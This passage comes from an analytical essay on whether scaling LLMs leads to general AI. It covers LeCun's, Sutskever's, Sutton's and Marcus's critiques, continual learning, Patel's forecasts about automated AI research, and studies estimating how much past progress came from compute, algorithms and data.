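which is smallest at p = ½. The same is true of the matching pixel on the right. The best prediction is therefore a picture with two half-transparent balls, which will never occur. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on LeCun's July 2023 keynote at MIT, records this as his reason for abandoning generative models: they can predict only an average of all the possible outcomes.

More data would not remove the uncertainty, because what happens next often depends on things that have not been observed. In LeCun's example of a camera recording the corner of a room, the current frame does not show whether somebody will walk in or the light will change. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) reports LeCun's broader claim in Seoul that understanding language "turns out to be easy" and understanding the real world does not. LeCun also attributed the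 strength of LLMs in code and mathematics to the predictability of those sequences.

The simple form of the argument is too weak, because averaging results from asking a model for one best frame. Engineers can instead have the model predict pixels one at a time, assigning a probability to each of the 256 possible values, or compress patches of an image into tokens from a fixed list. They can also train a network to turn random noise into one plausible frame after another. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora produce sharp pictures of one outcome, without the half-transparent balls that result from averaging.

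This reply does not answer a stronger version of LeCun's argument. Even if a network can generate a realistic frame, most of the detail it has to get right is irrelevant to acting in the world. In a film of a car on a tree-lined street, the movement of the leaves takes far more numbers to describe than the path of the car, and nobody can predict how the leaves will move. Training that rewards accuracy on every pixel uses much of the network's capacity on the leaves. LeCun told the robotics researchers that a world model, meaning a learned model of how a situation will change, does not need to produce realistic video or reproduce every physical detail. It should learn the abstract regularities that a machine can predict and use. His own design, JEPA, predicts those regularities and ignores the rest.

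That makes it a claim about efficiency rather than possibility, and experiments can test it. It also applies more to video generators than to LLMs. To conclude that LLMs are limited, LeCun also needs the premise that human-level intelligence requires learning from something like the physical world. He openly accepts this premise, saying in a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* that intelligence cannot appear "without some grounding in some reality". He added that the reality could be simulated, so his position is more open to systems that learn inside a computer than his examples of cats and dishwashers suggest.

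### Computation per token

The other argument is about how an LLM arrives at an answer. The network passes the text through its layers once to produce each token. For the largest Llama 3 model, this takes about 810 billion operations, at two per parameter, plus some for attention to the earlier text. If the model has to reply at once with yes or no, it does the same amount of computation whether the question is "Is 7 a prime number?" or the same question about a 30-digit number. A person would answer the first immediately and work on the second for a long time.

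LeCun describes a single pass through the network as a reaction. He borrows psychology's distinction between System 1, which covers things people do without conscious thought, such as getting up from a chair, and System 2, which covers deliberate thinking about what to do and in what order. He argues that deliberate thinking is a search in which the system imagines an action, predicts the result, checks how close it is to the goal and tries something else if it falls short. A plan of six actions with ten options at each step has a million possible sequences, so hard problems need more searching than easy ones. A network that does a fixed amount of work before answering cannot search more when a problem is harder.

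He applies the point to software as well as to robots. In Seoul he said that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" has to predict the consequences of its own actions, or nobody can be sure that it will act safely or finish the task. At Brown he complained that almost none of the AI agents then in fashion could make such predictions.

The usual reply is that an LLM can write out its reasoning before answering, which is known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes triggers another pass through the network, with everything written so far as input. If the Llama model writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it does about 1,000 times as much computation. More importantly, it does more steps in sequence, because each pass builds on the last, so 1,000 passes through its 126 layers amount to 126,000 sequential steps.

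Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and a text lists 1,000 swaps of two cups. To say immediately where the ball ends up, the network has to combine all the swaps within its 126 layers. If it can write out intermediate steps first, it only has to note the ball's position after each swap, a trivial step each time.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out the general result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that fairly weak circuits can solve, namely circuits whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, such circuits cannot solve the cup problem for lists of every length. A transformer can solve it if it can write a number of steps proportional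 to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the input length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the standard definition of a tractable problem.

The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them or that the number of steps will be practical. Still, it shows that the fixed-computation argument does not prove that LLMs cannot plan. Search is a computation like any other, and a model can write down a possible action and its expected result, reject it and try another.

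### LeCun's answer

LeCun raised this reply himself in the September 2026 keynote. He presented the chain of thought as one of two things LLMs do to compensate for the lack of reasoning within a single pass, and said it generates far more tokens than necessary. He was criticizing the method as inefficient, while granting that the extra tokens supply some of the missing reasoning.

LeCun's deeper objection is to thinking in words. In the Fridman interview, he pointed out that people do many tasks by manipulating a mental model of the situation, without using language. Someone fitting a sofa through a doorway, for example, imagines turning it rather than describing the angles in words. LeCun wants machines to search for solutions in the same way, using a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. An LLM can write "if I pull the cloth,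 the glass will fall", but he doubts that it grasps cause and effect reliably enough for a plan built on such sentences to work.

This shifts the disagreement from how much a network computes per token to whether an LLM can predict the consequences of actions accurately enough to plan with. The answer could differ between fields, which would explain the exceptions LeCun made in Seoul. In programming and mathematics, the consequences of a step are written in symbols, and a model can often check them by running the program or a proof checker. To check a prediction about pulling a tablecloth, the model would need a robot or a good simulator.

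### What counts as a language model

LeCun developed much of his case when LLMs were trained on text and produced text. The leading models of 2026 also take in images, use tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and go through long reinforcement learning. Each change weakens a different part of his case, and he has not said clearly which of these systems he still counts as LLMs.

The claim about text alone may well be true, but it doesn't cover a model that has learned from pictures and video. LeCun evidently still calls such a model an LLM, since he said in Seoul that LLMs capture the knowledge in text, images and video. His objection to these models therefore has to rest on the argument about cause and effect.

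Tools complicate the claim about planning. An LLM that calls a chess engine benefits from a search over millions of positions. One that writes and runs a physics simulation is using a world model, although a programmer or the LLM wrote that model and the network did not learn it from observation. LeCun could say that the intelligence is in the tool, but people also plan with maps and calculators.

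Reinforcement learning matters most, because it lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts. In the September keynote, LeCun asked why imitation of huge amounts of data was still the only way to train agents. This no longer described the leading LLMs in 2026, since developers were by then spending heavily on reinforcement learning. LeCun also told Fridman that a simulated reality is enough for grounding. If so, a model that spends months writing programs and testing whether they run has some grounding in at least a digital reality.

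LeCun's exception for a "major redesign" would make his claim impossible to disprove if any LLM that succeeded counted as redesigned. A fair test would be to look at the core of the first human-level system. If most of its ability comes from a network that learned by predicting tokens and still chooses its actions one token at a time, LeCun's broad claim is false, even if developers have added cameras and tools. If the system plans with a separate model that learned to predict the physical world, he is right, even if an LLM produces its language.

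## The view that scale needs new ideas

Several prominent researchers think, for reasons different from LeCun's, that today's methods lack something more compute will not supply. They disagree about what is missing and whether developers can add it to an LLM. They most often cite the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, as people do at work.

### Sutskever on generalisation

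Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it built GPT-3. He now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, since they had a recipe and a larger training run gave a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and compute is already so large that Sutskever doubts another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do. So he expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

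He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Sutskever thinks models lack good generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to situations unlike their training. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, then generate more. Developers also tend to choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. That could explain why a model with excellent scores might introduce a second bug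 when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

Sutskever's argument from human learning is more careful than LeCun's. He thinks the teenager who quickly learns to drive is a weak example, because evolution may have supplied most of the vision that driving requires. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. He concludes that people have a better learning method than models because they learn mathematics and programming reliably from little data, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. This does not quite follow, since people may be reusing older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case part of what models lack would be compute.

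Sutskever doubts that finding a better method requires the largest computers. AlexNet, the image recogniser that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. SSI has raised $3 billion, which he considers enough to prove an idea. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He would not say what his idea is, so nobody outside SSI can assess it.

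### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" is that general methods which exploit computation win in the end. Many people cite it as a reason to scale up LLMs, but Sutton does not. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that LLMs mimic people and do not work out for themselves what to do. The phrase "a dead end", used in the headline to describe his view of LLMs, is Patel's.

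Sutton distinguishes between predicting what a person would say and predicting what will happen. If a shopkeeper asks an LLM whether to cut prices, the model can answer as an experienced adviser would. But if the shopkeeper follows the advice and profits fall, the model's parameters don't change. Sutton thinks a learner needs a goal, because without one no answer is better than any other. He thinks it also has to compare its predictions with what happens and adjust when they differ.

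For this reason, LLMs only partly fit the Bitter Lesson. They use enormous computation, as Sutton recommends, but they get their knowledge from what people have written, and in his history of AI, methods that relied on human knowledge eventually lost. He expects LLMs to reach the limits of human data and be replaced by systems that produce their own data by acting. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which improved on the earlier AlphaGo by learning without human knowledge of how to play.

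Patel asked why developers could not start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into that approach. His reply concerns how researchers behave, so it cannot show that combining the two methods would fail. Sutton also described the Bitter Lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

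Sutton's complaint about goals fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning, which rewards success. He accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, such as finding a proof, but said that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Programming falls in between, because a model that runs its code during training sees what happens. His criticism still applies to every kind of task in one respect, because this learning normally stops when the developer releases the model.

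Sutton and LeCun both want machines to learn a model of the world, but LeCun wants them to learn largely by watching, and Sutton by acting and seeing the results.

### Hassabis and Marcus

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, to require both scale and new ideas. In December 2025 he said that developers must scale current systems as far as possible, because those systems will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. He has named continual learning and long-term planning among the abilities still missing.

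The view that scale needs new ideas is a sensible guide to dividing a research budget, but it is hard to test. Almost any successful system will contain something its makers can call a breakthrough, and a supporter of the compute view could accept the same history and call that addition a refinement.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He favors them because he thinks neural networks are unreliable at applying abstract rules to cases unlike their training examples, as he has argued since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). Symbolic programs don't have this problem. For example, a program that follows the usual procedure for long multiplication works on numbers of any length, because the procedure is written to apply to any digit and isn't learned from examples.

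In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus counted the use of tools as partial confirmation of his view. When an LLM writes a program to multiply two long numbers and a computer runs it, a symbolic system does the exact calculation. Developers did add such tools partly because the networks alone made mistakes, which supports Marcus's point. But the network still has to determine what to compute and write the program, which is usually harder. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language, so exact reasoning does not always need a symbolic tool.

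### Learning on the job

An LLM can learn within a conversation, but what it learns stays in its context, the text it can take in at one time. Its parameters do not change, so the next conversation starts from the same point as the last. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called this a "huge bottleneck". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for later ones improved, but the improvement was gone by the end of the session.

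Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving a student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and handing written notes to the next student. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. Some coding tools already work like this, summarising a long session so that the model can continue. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would sometimes undo an improvement it had helped to make because the summary left out the reason for the change.

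The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but Sutton pointed out that training a network on something new often damages what it already knew. Reinforcement learning also usually relies on many attempts with a clear score for each, while an employee gets only a few corrections a week, often vague ones. Patel doubted that a model could turn an editor's general comments into a good set of practice problems.

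Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thought people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. He argued that models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thought that something other than difficulty learning on the job was holding models back in most useful tasks.

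Notes can do more than the saxophone comparison suggests. By September 2026, a sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) described an AI agent that used a file of Patel's preferences to suggest edits and choose clips. An advertisement is weak evidence of the agent's quality, and two months later Patel still said AI could not be his video editor.

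With a full solution, copies of a model could learn thousands of different jobs at once and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. Sutskever similarly wants to build something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any profession.

### Patel's change of mind

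In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work as easily and quickly as a person. He was still sceptical that December, when he argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) that there would be little point in training models in advance to use Excel or a web browser if they were about to learn on the job, and that if they were not, AGI was not imminent. He expected early versions of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

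Some people had told him that AI research would soon be automated and that the automated researchers would then find the missing learning method. In a recording on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will "make it up in volume".

On 13 November 2026, Patel accepted a version of that argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

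AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI laboratory mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and it can measure both. Many advances also come from combining existing ideas. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has argued to Patel that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

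Patel also cites evidence that the process has started. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because it used AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

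Patel still considers continual learning an important unsolved problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he repeats that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. But he now thinks automated research could close the gap by fitting as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into one year, which would produce systems as general as people. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* had made nearly the same argument in a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, giving even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028.

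The weak point in this argument is the assumption that measurable progress will lead to the missing ability. METR's finding concerns well-scoped tasks, and nobody knows whether inventing a new way to learn is one. Cindy Wu, a reader whose objection Patel discusses, wrote that turning a vague goal into a measure that models cannot game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Such a measure would show whether a new method works but gives little guidance on where to look for one. Lambert (2026) predicts in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that AI will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

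Researchers who expect fast progress also take the gap seriously. When Patel asked in September 2026 what could prevent superintelligence by 2036, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named poor generalisation combined with a failure to solve continual learning. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some of the generalisation needed.

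### Where the predictions differ

If Sutskever is right, models will keep improving at whatever developers train them to do, while related skills lag behind, until someone finds a way for models to learn from much less practice. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive between about 2030 and 2045. That system could still start by training on text. Sutton's view implies the stronger claim that systems learning mainly from their own experience will overtake those that start by training on human writing, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo.

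Hassabis expects scaled-up versions of current models to remain a central part of the first AGI. Sutton expects something else to replace them, and LeCun would give them at most a supporting role. If Marcus is right, networks will stay unreliable at exact reasoning unless they have symbolic tools, so a network that became reliable at it without them would be strong evidence against his view.

Patel's forecast is the easiest to check because it has a date and an order of events. Patel expects AI to take over AI research first, and systems that learn as people do to follow by 2030. If by 2030 laboratories have automated most of their research but their models still cannot learn a new job by doing it, the forecast will have been wrong, and the outcome will be closer to Patel's earlier joke.

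## How much of past progress came from compute, algorithms and data

Researchers can estimate how much compute went into a model, but they cannot measure improvements in methods as directly, so most studies treat algorithmic progress as a remainder. They estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The remainder also includes gains from better data and any errors in the compute figures, unless a study separates them out.

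According to the commonly quoted figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. These gains multiply, so we can compare them using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithms of 5, 2 and 6 are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.78. If efficiency doubles each year, compute's share of the combined gain is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30), or 70%. If efficiency grows sixfold, the share is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.78), or 47%. Compute could therefore account for more or less than half of the gain, depending on how fast efficiency grew within that range.

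### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most of the debate starts from one study. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, each tested on one of three standard collections of text. They took the three-term loss formula from the Chinchilla paper and let each parameter and each training token count for more as the years passed:

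effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

They then fitted a and b to the results, trying about 90 variants of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods helped as much as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. In base-10 logarithms, the gains are 6 for compute and 4.3 for methods, so compute accounts for 58% of the total. Later papers usually date the 22,000-fold figure to 2012–2023, the period the data cover.

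Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, larger models and more text account for 93% of the improvement in prediction, and better methods for 7%. Between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, the split is 59% to 41%. Across all their comparisons, scaling accounts for 60 to 95%. They estimate that the transformer itself contributed a factor of 7.2, about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, but the confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 46.

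Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. Newer models also tend to be larger, so the effect of a later date is hard to separate from the effect of more compute. Their formula cannot distinguish between learning more from the same text and choosing better text. A later version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* widened the range for the halving time to between 2 and 22 months, so efficiency could have multiplied by anywhere from 1.5 to 64 each year.

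The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how estimates can be biased if this is false. If companies with better methods use less text because they can stay ahead with less, the models trained on the most text come from companies with worse methods. Extra text then looks less useful than it is, and the fit attributes too much progress to better methods. If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes too little progress to methods. In Whitfill's simulation, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

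Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, loss falls with data with an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference makes their rate of progress nine times too fast, so compute requirements would have halved every six years instead of every eight months. This correction is probably much too large, because the two exponents describe different quantities and would differ even without any bias. The formula that Ho and colleagues preferred leaves out the floor, the part of the loss that never shrinks, so their exponent describes the whole loss. The experimental exponent describes only the loss above the floor. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and does not endorse a particular correction.

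### Removing innovations one at a time

An experiment avoids these statistical problems because the researcher chooses how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

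Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the curve that the network applies to numbers inside each layer, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer way of encoding token order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Adam, a rule that adjusts each parameter at its own pace, gave a 1.67-fold gain over the simpler rule it replaced. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it. Different learning rate schedules were within 5% of each other.

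These gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components at once to recreate something close to the 2017 transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33. Multiplying the losses from replacing each component separately had predicted a factor of 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Engineers chose the old components to work together, and did the same with the new ones, so swapping a single component exaggerates its importance.

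At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design before 2017. The team then multiplied that figure by estimates from other papers for innovations it had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained if efficiency really improved 22,000-fold.

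### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. After they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, the remainder followed a power law for both networks, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

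That small difference has a large effect. Ten times as much compute lowers a transformer's loss above the floor by 19%, while an LSTM needs about 24 times as much for the same reduction. The transformer's compute advantage over an LSTM of equal quality therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget. Within the range tested, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. The transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the improvements since then give nearly the same benefit at every scale.

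The team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which it takes as typical of notable models in 2023. It also included the switch to the Chinchilla way of dividing a budget between model size and text, which matters more in larger training runs. The gains then look like this:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
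| Better split between model size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the gain, and both depend on scale. The result is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data may explain part of the difference, as may many small innovations that the team did not count. Fogelson, one of the co-authors, has said that the paper does not claim data accounts for all of it.

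The 352 is the least reliable number in the table. The training runs used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI, in a review of this research by Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, puts the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷. The result therefore depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would fall from 3,360 to 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers and never did the same for LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. The evidence that transformers scale better is stronger than the evidence for how much better, since Kaplan and colleagues had also seen LSTMs fall behind in 2020.

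If the finding holds, a laboratory's compute budget determines how much it gains from better algorithms. The team estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law. At the frontier, the same advances improved efficiency by a factor of thousands. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar comparison using figures from the first version of the paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold for developers whose compute budgets followed the trend, and 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer.

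*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another possible reason why so many of the gains depend on scale. Developers may have found these algorithms because they were increasing compute and needed methods that worked well at large scale. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have looked for different ideas and found more that helped small models. The pattern of past gains would then reflect what researchers were looking for as well as which improvements were possible.

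### When the same models show rapid progress or none

When an algorithm's efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method it is compared with. Suppose a company uses the same design for several years, a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, and only increases the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its models' efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers.

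Both calculations are correct. The company had one good idea before the period began, and each increase in compute widened that idea's advantage over an LSTM. But a forecaster who took the 63% as evidence of a steady supply of new ideas would wrongly expect efficiency to keep improving after compute stopped growing.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the main objection to the eight-month halving time. He argues that the method of Ho and colleagues keeps counting the benefit of the 2017 switch to transformers as if it were new progress each year. A reader replied that the data include models of different dates and sizes, so the fit could in principle separate the effect of date from that of compute. If later models were no better at the same compute, it should find no progress. This is a fair defence, but the reader conceded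 that date and compute are so closely linked in the data that the results are very noisy. More data of the same kind may not help soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured progress by looking directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, but its estimates varied very widely, and there were too few suitable models to test whether the gains depended on scale.

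### Comparing 809 released models

Another group at MIT used test scores instead of loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

They used a regression, a statistical fit, to predict each model's score from its training compute, release period and developer. They treated any difference between the predicted and actual scores as specific to the model. The regression works with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a model's chance of being right to its chance of being wrong, because scores level off as they approach 100%. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

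Models from the last part of the period had log-odds 0.69 higher than equally large models from the first part. Getting the same increase from compute alone would have taken 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much. This is the shared gain from methods that spread through the field in under two years. Differences between companies could be larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. Within the same company, after adjusting for date, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

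That last figure probably overstates how unpredictable pretraining is. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of far fewer base models, and Mertens and colleagues generally gave each fine-tuned model the token count of its base. Two models with the same compute figure may therefore differ only in what happened after pretraining. A model specialised for some other task would also look inefficient on an exam.

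Compute is the largest factor in the performance of the best models. The best early model in the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and the best late one is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. In the regression, compute explains 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. The increase between them is 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the company 0.3, while 1.3 was lost because GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model. Compute's contribution is therefore more than 100% of the improvement, so it isn't a share in the usual sense.

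This result depends heavily on a figure that OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B and four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model. If GPT-4.5 really used a tenth as much, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and the model would look much less wasteful. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when they left out the 16 models whose compute they had taken from the same source of estimates. Llama 2 is also a questionable starting point, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, months earlier.

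Further from the frontier, methods matter more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally. When small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. These data therefore support the claim that compute drives AI progress if the question is how the best model improved, and the claim that better methods do if the question is how a given ability came to need so much less compute.

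These numbers depend on the benchmark. When the researchers repeated the MMLU-Pro analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11 instead of 7.5, and the spread within companies was 186 instead of 41. Compute still explained about three-quarters of the best models' performance.

### Better data

None of these studies directly measures the effect of better training text. Before most of them appeared, Beren Millidge of Zyphra argued that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2 are designed and trained in nearly the same way, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. He thinks the main reason is that Qwen3 was trained on more text, and that this text was much closer to the tasks people want models to do.

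Epoch AI considers this the best argument for crediting data. Companies have moved from almost unfiltered web pages to text that they clean, select and increasingly generate with other models, and they spend billions of dollars doing so. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, was earning more than $1 billion a year by 2025. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text, show how much such text can improve a small model, and they are probably one reason that Microsoft looks so efficient in the regression.

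Millidge suggested testing this directly by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute. Patel and Han published such an experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on the different combinations with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text ran from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, up to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program trained to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on any one collection of text is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text.

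At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data produced a 12.0-fold gain and six years of better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Patel and Han also compared the newest recipe and data with the oldest pair and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains gives 44. The gains overlap, as those from the components of a transformer did, so a developer who improved both data and recipe should not expect the gains to multiply.

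The choice of test also favours data. Filters such as UltraFineWeb's select informative English prose, which helps with exam questions. The Pile, a 2020 collection that added legal opinions, patents, computer code and scientific papers, did worse than the Reddit-based text on these tests, although a developer building a programming model might well have preferred it. Patel and Han also think their figures leave out the most important work on recipes. That work made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not require.

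Filtering training data may help larger models less. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large web archive, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version for as long as training kept helping. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the full sample. These larger models could even learn something from pages after the researchers shuffled the words, presumably because related words still appeared together.

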